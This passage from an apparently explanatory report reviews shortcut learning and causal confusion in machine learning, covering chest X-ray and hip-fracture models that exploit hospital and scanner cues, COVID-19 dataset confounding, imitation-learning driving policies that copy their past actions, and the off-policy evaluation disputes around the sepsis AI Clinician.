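| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals have equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the disease, and the inside and outside scores agree. As the rates move apart, the inside score clearly rises and the Indiana score tends to fall. The fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and its scores have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way.

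Part of the original gap in disease rates came from differences in labelling. Mount Sinai images were labelled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A network that recognises Mount Sinai images is therefore partly predicting the labelling standard.

### Hip fractures and the machine that took the picture

Several of the same researchers then asked how accurate a model would remain if the shortcuts stopped working. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could predict which scanner model took each one (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the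 order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Records of hospital procedures, such as the scanner, department and priority, predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89.

They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose an equal number of images without fractures for comparison. If the model was relying on the bone, its score should hardly depend on which comparison patients were chosen.

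| Comparison patients resembled the fracture patients in | AUC |
|---|---|
| nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| age and sex | 0.76 |
| age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| all of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. Matching only on age and sex, as some earlier studies did, would have made the model look sound.

This model was weak, though. To compare many models quickly, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels square, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and kept ten numbers from the output. Only 572 of the training images showed a fracture. The researchers ran the same matching test on a stronger hip-fracture network, which Gale and colleagues had built from the X-rays of emergency patients in Australia. That network first located the hip joint and then analysed it at 1,024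 pixels square. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on. A network that detects fractures well has little to gain from recognising the scanner, so models probably rely on shortcuts most where the disease is hardest to detect.

### COVID-19 and two separate piles of images

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and several took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Adjusting for the source can't help, because neither collection contains both positive and negative images to compare. A 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science calls this "worst-case confounding".

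In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Their positives were 408 X-rays that a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negatives were the NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. They also made a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, which they expected to be less prone to shortcuts. They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on the other. Both models had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from their own dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling didn't explain it.

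They used three methods to find out what the network relied on. The first was a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on journal figures, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not what changes to the image would alter that output. To find those changes, the researchers trained a pair of generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and vice versa. The redrawn images had more or less haze in the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they often had different markers and borders too. The original classifier's output reliably changed when it was given the redrawn images.

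The third method was to edit images by hand. In one pair, exchanging the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative one's predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive one's fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other features were keeping it positive. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the prediction, although the model still classified that image as negative.

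Some of these shortcuts work in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either one, and patient position differed between positive and negative cases in both. The score of 0.76 may therefore still overstate how well the network detects the disease. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably infer that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure that share directly.

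*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) later examined the datasets themselves, using small "detective" networks that were each built to respond to one kind of shortcut. Positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was a Spanish COVID-19 collection like the one DeGrave and colleagues had combined with older negative images, which suggests that the mixing caused much of the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

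The models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Multiple hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong referral

A misleading score can harm patients when someone acts on it. Suppose the two invented hospitals refer every patient with a high score for further tests. The classifier catches 360 of the 400 pneumonia cases, a sensitivity of 90%. But it misses all 40 ill patients at Hospital B, where the disease is rare, and refers all 640 healthy patients at Hospital A, where it is common.

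The networks in the 2018 study showed the same distortion to a lesser degree. Zech and colleagues set thresholds to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test. The network trained on both hospitals flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia on the pooled images, but 77% on the NIH images alone and 77% on the Indiana images. A hospital that bought the system to reduce its radiologists' workload would find that it flagged most patients without pneumonia. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the system would then miss more pneumonia cases.

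A shortcut can also come from treatment, and then testing at other hospitals may not reveal it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung. It will do well in any hospital that treats the condition this way. But a patient who arrives in the emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung has no tube, so the network may fail to flag a patient who needs one.

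Models that detect hip fractures carry a similar risk. Guidelines recommend an MRI scan when the X-ray looks normal but the doctor still strongly suspects a fracture. A model that relies on the scanner and the priority of the order would give a low score to a patient who had a routine X-ray on an outpatient scanner. If that score reassures the doctor, the patient won't get an MRI. A patient already marked as urgent would probably have had one even without the model.

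### Context that doctors use too

Much of this information is arguably legitimate. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and these patients have pneumonia more often. Radiologists also interpret images better when they know the patient's history. Scanner type can help predict pneumonia without causing it, just as a forecast is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

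Badgeley and colleagues accept this for a system that works without a doctor, and say it then doesn't matter whether anyone knows the system is using context. They are concerned about systems that advise a doctor, who already knows the context and may count it twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and an old person who has just fallen has four times the usual odds, which brings the risk to 11%. If the model also multiplies the odds by four, but only because it recognised the scanner that such patients usually go to, a doctor who applies both factors will estimate the risk at 33%.

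To estimate the harm from double counting, they simulated a doctor who treats the model's score as independent evidence. Patient information alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Naively adding the image score raised it to 0.84, while a model that combined everything properly reached 0.86. The advice therefore still helped on average, and double counting lowered the AUC slightly. But AUC measures only how patients are ranked, so it doesn't capture errors in the size of the risk, such as a doctor reading an 11% risk as 33%.

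Their allowance for systems that work alone seems too generous. If a hospital replaces a scanner or moves it to another ward, the scores will change even though the patients have not, and only people who knew that the model relied on the scanner will know why. Context is safer as a separate, visible input. A doctor can then see how much it contributed and correct it, and the hospital can update it when equipment changes.

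Even visible context is unreliable evidence of disease when it records what doctors have already concluded. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, distinguish marks with no relevance, such as a device's watermark, from marks that have a medical meaning but no effect on the disease, such as the lines dermatologists draw on skin. A model that relies on those lines reproduces the dermatologist's suspicion, so it can't help a patient whom no dermatologist has examined. In some skin-cancer datasets, sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a model trained on them could miss a melanoma that has a plaster next to it.

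### Identical machines and newer models

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals could avoid the problem by all buying the same machine. They studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique in which tissue absorbs laser pulses and gives off ultrasound. Their data were calf scans from 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. The scans came from two devices of the same model.

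The devices had different noise patterns and different faulty sensors. The researchers corrected these faults as far as they could, which made the images look much more alike. A network still identified the device with an AUC of 1.0, and with an AUC of 0.98 when given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch.

They then trained networks to detect the disease, varying how strongly disease and device were correlated in the training data. With no correlation, the network did equally well on both devices. With a correlation of 0.5, it tended to classify people as ill on one device and healthy on the other. (If there are equal numbers of ill and healthy people and each device scans half of the total, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the people scanned on one device are ill, compared with 25% on the other.) The bias was already visible at 0.25. Diagnosis, with an AUC of about 0.77, was much harder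 than recognising the device, which encouraged the network to use the device as a shortcut. The two devices were different versions of the same scanner model, so identical machines might differ less.

As in the pneumonia experiment with equal rates, balancing the training data removed the bias even though the network could still detect the device. However, balancing meant discarding scans from a dataset that was already small. Bender and colleagues also warn that a single device can produce the same problem as it ages. If a study scans its patients in the first year and its healthy volunteers in the second, and the sensor wears out in between, that wear will distinguish the two groups.

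Large general-purpose models that answer medical questions can take a different shortcut and ignore the image. Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) summarises a stress test of six flagship models from the time of GPT-5 on six medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly after the researchers had removed the images, and trivial changes to the wording could flip their answers. Some of those correct answers may be legitimate, because a patient's age and symptoms can be enough to suggest the likely diagnosis. But if a model can pass a benchmark without the X-rays, the benchmark doesn't measure whether it can read them. The result is stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about current models, because newer generations have replaced GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Anyone can repeat the test on a newer model by deleting the images and comparing the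 scores.

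## Self-driving cars: policies that copy their own last action

A driving policy's steering and braking affect what the car's cameras capture a moment later, whereas an X-ray model has no influence on the next X-ray it receives. A pattern that held throughout the records can therefore stop holding as soon as the policy starts to drive, even on the same roads and in the same car.

Imitation learning fits a policy to records of an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, each record pairs what the sensors showed at one moment with what the driver did, and a network learns to predict the action from the sensor data. Causal confusion is the failure that results when the network bases its predictions on things that didn't cause the driver's actions.

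### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B can drive, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

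Model A can look accurate, as in this invented example. Suppose the log contains ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and the light lags the pedal by one picture. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong for one picture when braking starts and one when it ends, so it matches the driver in 598 of 600 pictures, or 99.7%. A network that detected pedestrians but was wrong on 1% of the pictures would score lower. The ranking would be the same on held-out data, because a human operates the pedal there too.

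The light is off when the brake-light rule starts driving, so the rule doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. In the log, P(brake | light on) is 97%. But P(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver brakes when somebody switches the light on by hand, is only 5%, the driver's usual rate, because the driver would ignore the light.

Covering the dashboard doesn't remove the problem if the policy also receives the car's speed or its recent path. Drivers who are braking now were usually braking a moment ago, so any trace of the last action predicts the next one. A network can even work out the speed from two consecutive pictures. (A sepsis model described below copied past drug doses in a similar way.)

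This is why extra inputs can make driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared otherwise identical networks with and without the car's past positions as input. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the network without it. But it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

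Leaving out the history can also deprive a policy of useful information. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, Swamy (2022) gives the example of a car whose sensors miss a stop sign. The car could still infer that it should stop by watching the cars around it slow down over several moments. But a policy that receives the history may repeat its own past actions, and Swamy describes driving policies that begin a turn and then keep turning in circles.

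### Searching for the real causes

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy that tests possible causes by intervention. It starts by splitting the input into separate variables, such as the position of a pedestrian and the state of the light. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Training a separate policy for each would take too long, so they train one network on all of them:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

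Here X is the list of variables and G is a list of ones and zeros. Multiplying them entry by entry (⊙) blanks out every variable that G marks with a zero. The network also receives G, which distinguishes a blanked variable from one whose value is actually zero. Training picks a new G at random each time, so a single network can act as a policy for any set of causes.

The next step is to choose a set, and one of the two ways to do this is to ask the expert. The researchers run a mixture of the policies, collect the situations in which the policies disagree most, and ask what the expert would do in them. They then choose the set whose policy agrees best with the answers. For the car, a useful situation to ask about would be one with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off.

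The other way is to let the policies act. Each run uses one set of variables and yields a total score. A linear regression estimates how much each variable raises or lowers the score, and later runs favour the sets with higher estimated scores. This avoids having to try every set, of which there are about a billion with 30 variables. But the regression assumes that the variables' contributions add up, which could mislead the search if two variables are useful only together.

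They tested the method on a car that has to climb out of a valley (MountainCar), a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. In each, they added the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari games, this was a symbol on the screen. Ordinary cloning then needed many more demonstrations to match its performance without the previous action, or failed altogether. In Pong, cloning with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better than cloning without it, but scored lower when playing the game.

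Letting the policies act recovered most of the lost performance on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of runs, and the search identified the true causes in both. On Pong and UpNDown, the resulting policy performed as well as one trained on the same compressed images without the symbol. Asking the expert helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

The method depends on having separate variables. When the researchers scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed real causes with the previous action, the score fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers (closer to zero is better). Camera images are mixed in this way too, so a second network has to separate them into variables first. Test runs are also much safer in Pong than on a road, where a policy that ignores pedestrians might hit one before the regression rules that policy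 out.

The stored records could not have replaced these experiments. In the MountainCar data, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 bits for the two real causes. A standard check tests which variables still carry information about the next action once the previous state and action are known. All three dropped below 0.03 bits, because the game's physics determines the current state from the previous state and action, so the check would have indicated that none of them caused the expert's actions.

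Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene more mildly by varying the state in which a run begins. If someone sets a brake light at random before the start, the light is unrelated to earlier braking. Their method needs no expert answers or scores, and they proved that under certain assumptions it never discards a real cause. They tested it on two simple simulated machines.

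### Cars that stop and don't restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in more realistic driving. The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, to train a policy to imitate a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The policy received a camera image, the car's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

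In the recorded driving data, a car that is stopped, for example at a red light, nearly always stays stopped in the next moment. The policy therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Once the car had stopped, it often failed to start again, which the researchers called the inertia problem.

More data sometimes made this worse. The table shows results on empty streets for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving, all from one town. A timeout means the car neither crashed nor arrived in time.

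| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the monotony of ordinary driving. Another ninety hours mostly repeat the same few behaviours, so common patterns grow faster than variety. This explanation is plausible, but the row for the new town alone shows the opposite trend. The 10-hour policy also did better in the new town with new weather than without it, which suggests that some of these differences reflect quirks of the test. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could also change its results considerably.

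They partly remedied this by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image while it learned to drive. This encourages the network to use visual cues for how fast the car should go, such as free space or a traffic light, and to rely less on the speed reading. In the new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

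### Hiding the past during training

Engineers at Waymo dealt with the same problem by hiding information from the policy. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained the policy in *ChauffeurNet* on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a map-like drawing of the surroundings, with a trail of dots marking the car's past positions. They warn that a network can learn to rely on the dots, stopping at a stop sign only if they show that the car is already slowing down. When such a network drives, it never starts to slow down, so the car runs the sign.

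They therefore removed the trail from a random half of the training examples, which forced the network to predict the driver's actions from other inputs. They also added examples in which the car had drifted off course, as well as penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and the final policy drove a real car.

To find out what the policy responded to, the researchers ran 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and 20 with and without other vehicles. The policy behaved correctly in all of them. This is stronger evidence than a prediction score, because erasing the sign while keeping everything else the same is an intervention. A score would have been misleading here, since a simpler policy trained only to imitate predicted the human driver more accurately than the final policy but drove far worse and never recovered when started off course.

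The comparison doesn't show how much hiding the trail contributed, because every version hid it. De Haan and colleagues tried a related technique, blanking inputs at random during training. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper but on only one of the three Atari games.

### Wind, and a dispute over the word "confounder"

The brake light misleads although the real cause, the pedestrian, is in the picture. In other records the cause is missing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, give the example of a pilot who tries to fly a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. The log contains the drone's position and its actual heading, but neither the wind nor the heading the pilot intended. They write the recorded action as

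aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

where π is the pilot's rule, s is the position and each u is a gust. The earlier gust, uₜ₋₁, has also moved the drone to its present position sₜ. It therefore affects both the input and the output of the regression, which makes it an unmeasured confounder.

Suppose the pilot's rule is a = −0.5s, meaning that the pilot steers back by half the distance from the line. Suppose also that the earlier gust accounts for half of the variance in position and shifts the recorded heading by the same amount as the position. A line fitted to the records then has the slope

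−0.5 + Cov(u, s) / Var(s) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

so the clone learns not to correct its course at all.

The remedy uses the drone's previous position, sₜ₋₁, as an instrument, a variable that affects the input (the present position) but is unrelated to the confounder (the gust that came after sₜ₋₁). Dividing Cov(sₜ₋₁, aₜ) by Cov(sₜ₋₁, sₜ) therefore gives −0.5, the pilot's real rule. Swamy and colleagues extended this method to neural networks and tested it on simulated robots, to which they had added the disturbance themselves. With enough data, the method nearly matched the expert, while behavioural cloning did not. If the wind lasts longer, the analyst has to use an earlier position, which is less strongly related to the present one, and the estimates get worse.

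Following an earlier paper by Spencer and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues also object that the examples of de Haan and colleagues contain no confounder, because the learner observes everything that influenced the expert. They argue that the policy fails because it gets into situations that the expert's records don't cover. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) takes a middle position and models the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden confounder of the braking and the light.

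The wording matters because the two problems need different fixes. Recording the wind would solve the pilot's problem, but in the brake-light example the camera already captures the pedestrian, so adding a sensor would not help. In this report's terms, the brake light is a shortcut, and the policy's own driving makes it fail.

### Habits in an icy maze

Learning by trial and error doesn't always protect a policy from spurious correlations. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that a policy trained this way can create them through its own actions, a problem they call policy confounding.

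In one experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Early in training it wanders, so it has to remember the signal. Later it settles on an upper route for green and a lower one for purple. Its position now reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's runs, could no longer choose the right goal.

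Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored earlier runs, handled the ice when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only 10,000, it lost the steps from the agents' early wandering, and their performance on the ice declined. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the habit in this maze, but not in another where the agent had to fetch a key. Because the mazes are tiny, the results are better evidence of how such habits form than of how often they occur in practice.

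### Does scale cure causal confusion?

Large models learn mostly by predicting stored data, and developers increasingly use them to choose actions. Researchers disagree about whether more data and bigger networks will remove causal confusion.

The argument that more data won't solve the problem is strongest when the model can't observe what drivers are reacting to. Suppose drivers brake at junctions for cyclists the camera can't see, and these cyclists are common in some cities and rare in others. The chance of braking for the same image then differs between cities. A model trained on data from all of them learns an average, and more data won't make that average correct for any particular city. Adding data from the city where the car will drive helps only if the model can identify the city. Once the model is driving, it can also get into situations that don't appear in any city's data.

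In the brake-light example, the pedestrian is visible, so a model can eliminate its last two errors per minute only by responding to the pedestrian. A larger model with more data is more likely to do so. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about cause and effect, and can explain that brake lights don't cause braking, but a driving policy built on one may not use that knowledge.

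A more common reply is that offline training is only the first stage, and that fine-tuning by interaction supplies the missing interventions. A policy that waits for the brake light will crash in its first simulated emergency, and training can penalise the crash. Swamy points out that offline training teaches a policy what the expert does after the expert's own past actions, but in use the past actions are the policy's. Training on the policy's own runs removes this mismatch, and Swamy and coauthors proved that under certain conditions such training is necessary and sufficient for successful imitation. The 2019 experiments offer some support. On Hopper, including the previous action in the input made little difference to how well a policy learned when the training method compared its runs with the expert's, but this method needed about 1,500 runs.

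However, fine-tuning corrects only the confusions that its trials expose. The agents in the icy maze had learned by interaction from the start. It remains uncertain whether a practical number of trials can override patterns a policy has already learned from a vast set of records, including patterns that matter only in rare situations.

Recent robotics research still treats the problem as unsolved. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation because adding history often hurts performance. It uses a vision-language model to select a few meaningful moments from the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) measures how strongly a policy's actions depend on its earlier ones compared with the expert's, since this dependence can be too weak or too strong. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze data to direct the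 network towards relevant parts of the image. Robot policies can also rely on features of their surroundings that are irrelevant to the task. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), performance dropped drastically after a mild change in the surroundings.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested closed-loop training, in which the policy's actions affect what it encounters next. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, kept the first second of each, and gave the car alternative destinations, such as one that required a left turn where the human had gone straight. This produced 9,096 tests in which continuing the past motion was often wrong. They compared policies trained with imitation alone, with imitation plus reinforcement learning in a simulator, and with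 reinforcement learning alone.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.1% | 32.8% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

Adding reinforcement learning almost eliminated the stuck cars, but the share that crashed or left the road doubled, from 24.5% to 49.1%. On a real street, getting stuck is usually safer than either of these. "Stuck" includes every car that didn't arrive, crash or leave the road, so not all of these cars were copying their last action. The reinforcement learning used only about 10,000 scenes and simple simulated traffic, so the result doesn't set a limit on what closed-loop training can achieve. When Zhou and colleagues made the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road five times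 as heavy, fewer cars left the road (23.9% instead of 26.8%), but more collided (27.3% instead of 23.0%).

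## Sepsis: drug doses learned from intensive-care records

Researchers can run a driving policy in a simulator and count its crashes. Medicine has few such test environments, so researchers who learn a drug-dosing policy from patient records usually have to evaluate it from records too. The best-known attempt to learn such a policy concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

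In septic shock, intravenous fluids are no longer enough to maintain blood pressure, and over 40% of patients die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes the traditional treatment. Doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and then start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. Too much fluid or too high a dose of vasopressors can harm the patient, and experts still disagree about how to balance them. Practice therefore varies widely, so an algorithm has different choices to compare.

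### States, actions and a reward

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built a policy called the AI Clinician from 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar descriptions into 750 groups, which served as the patient's possible states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, where the lowest level of each was no dose. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

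From 80% of the stays they counted how often action a in state s led to each next state s′, and called this frequency T(s′ | s, a). The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all next states, R is the reward on reaching s′, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there. The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The computer starts with an arbitrary policy, works out these values, switches every state to its best action and repeats until nothing changes. T comes from patients to whom doctors chose to give the dose, so it measures the dose's effect only if the state contains every confounder.

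The finished policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. In a test on 79,073 stays at other American hospitals, it would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Without the discount, a death rate m gives a value of 100 − 200m, so 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8% (and even less with the discount). The actual in-hospital death rate was 16.4%. Trials of new sepsis treatments had been failing for more than a decade, so halving the death rate by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, and the way the 84.5 was calculated needs close scrutiny.

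### Weighting the patients whose doctors agreed

The estimate came from importance weighting, also called importance sampling. The method looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual for their state. A patient's weight is

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors, respectively, would choose the recorded action, and Π is the product over all steps. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

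For the thousand patients at the start of this report, each of whom received a single decision, the method works well if the hospital has recorded severity. To evaluate "treat nobody", it drops everyone the doctors treated. Doctors left 20% of the severe patients untreated, so each of those 100 has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each of the 400 untreated mild patients has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted death rate is

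(50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) / (100 × 5 + 400 × 1.25) = 30%

which is correct. If severity is missing, every untreated patient has a weight of 2 and the estimate falls back to the misleading 18%.

When treatment involves a series of decisions, a few patients dominate the estimate even when nothing is missing. Suppose 1,024 patients each go through ten steps with two possible actions, and the doctors choose the recommended action half the time. On average, only one patient receives the recommended treatment at all ten steps. That patient has a weight of 1,024 and everyone else has zero, so the estimated death rate is either 0% or 100%. The AI Clinician's developers reduced this problem by evaluating their policy as if it took the recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. In the example, the one full match would still have 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the total weight.

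Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem in real sepsis records. They learned a policy from the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 also had shorter stays, 3.7 steps (about 15 hours) compared with 13 for patients in general, because a short sequence is easier to match. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Komorowski and two of his co-authors on the AI Clinician also co-wrote this paper, which came out several months before the AI Clinician paper.

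A second method, fitted Q-evaluation, doesn't need whole sequences to match. It trains a model Q(s, a) on every recorded step, with the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward at that step and π(s′) is what the new policy would do next. Each round of training uses the previous round's Q to compute the targets, until the estimates settle. This uses all the records, but the model has to guess the results of actions that doctors seldom took in a given state. It also needs the state to contain every confounder. On the hospital's database without severity, it would report 18% again.

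In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used a diabetes simulator, which let them compare the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation with the policies' actual results. The estimates for reinforcement-learning policies were fairly accurate when the records kept their original timing. When the researchers averaged the records into two-hour or four-hour blocks, fitted Q-evaluation predicted that the new policies would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the policy that had generated the data, but in the simulator they only matched that policy or did worse.

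### Little treatment for the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues also noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so in the records aggressive treatment is associated with death, and almost nobody went without it. The algorithm then selects an action with little data over one with poor recorded outcomes. The AI Clinician's developers guarded against this by excluding any transition that occurred fewer than five times. They later reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had received it.

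Restricting a policy to familiar actions does not correct for missing variables. Gottesman and colleagues warn that clinicians have to judge whether any are missing, and they repeated the warning in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). Recorded information can also be lost when an algorithm compresses a patient's history into a state. Gottesman and colleagues clustered the same data into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatment choices.

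The AI Clinician's developers also cited as evidence that patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones died least often. A graph of deaths against the difference between actual and recommended doses is U-shaped and lowest at zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three graphs were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the low end of the dose range always looks safest. Most of the five dose levels are also tiny compared with the largest doses, so almost any policy recommends something close to zero on the scale of the graph.

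### One patient with low blood pressure

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the system in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and examined its recommendations for individual patients. They used records from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into hourly steps instead of four-hour ones. Their main example is one patient whose blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour stretch, during which the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. They attributed this to the reward, which depends only on survival, not blood pressure, and to the importance weighting, which lets a policy avoid a penalty for hard cases by choosing different treatments from the doctors.

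They also pointed out that in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that the developers built.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that nobody could draw conclusions from "a single cherry-picked trajectory", especially one produced by a different model from different patients. The patient was also unusual, because the doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for over ten hours with little change in dose. Komorowski and colleagues suspected that external factors explained this. They defended the reward by citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure or urine output did not improve survival or made it worse.

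The reply is right that one patient can't discredit a policy, and that Jeter and colleagues had excluded everyone whose doctors had decided against one of the two treatments. But if external factors did explain the doctors' behaviour, those factors were missing from the data, and any policy learned from such records also omits them.

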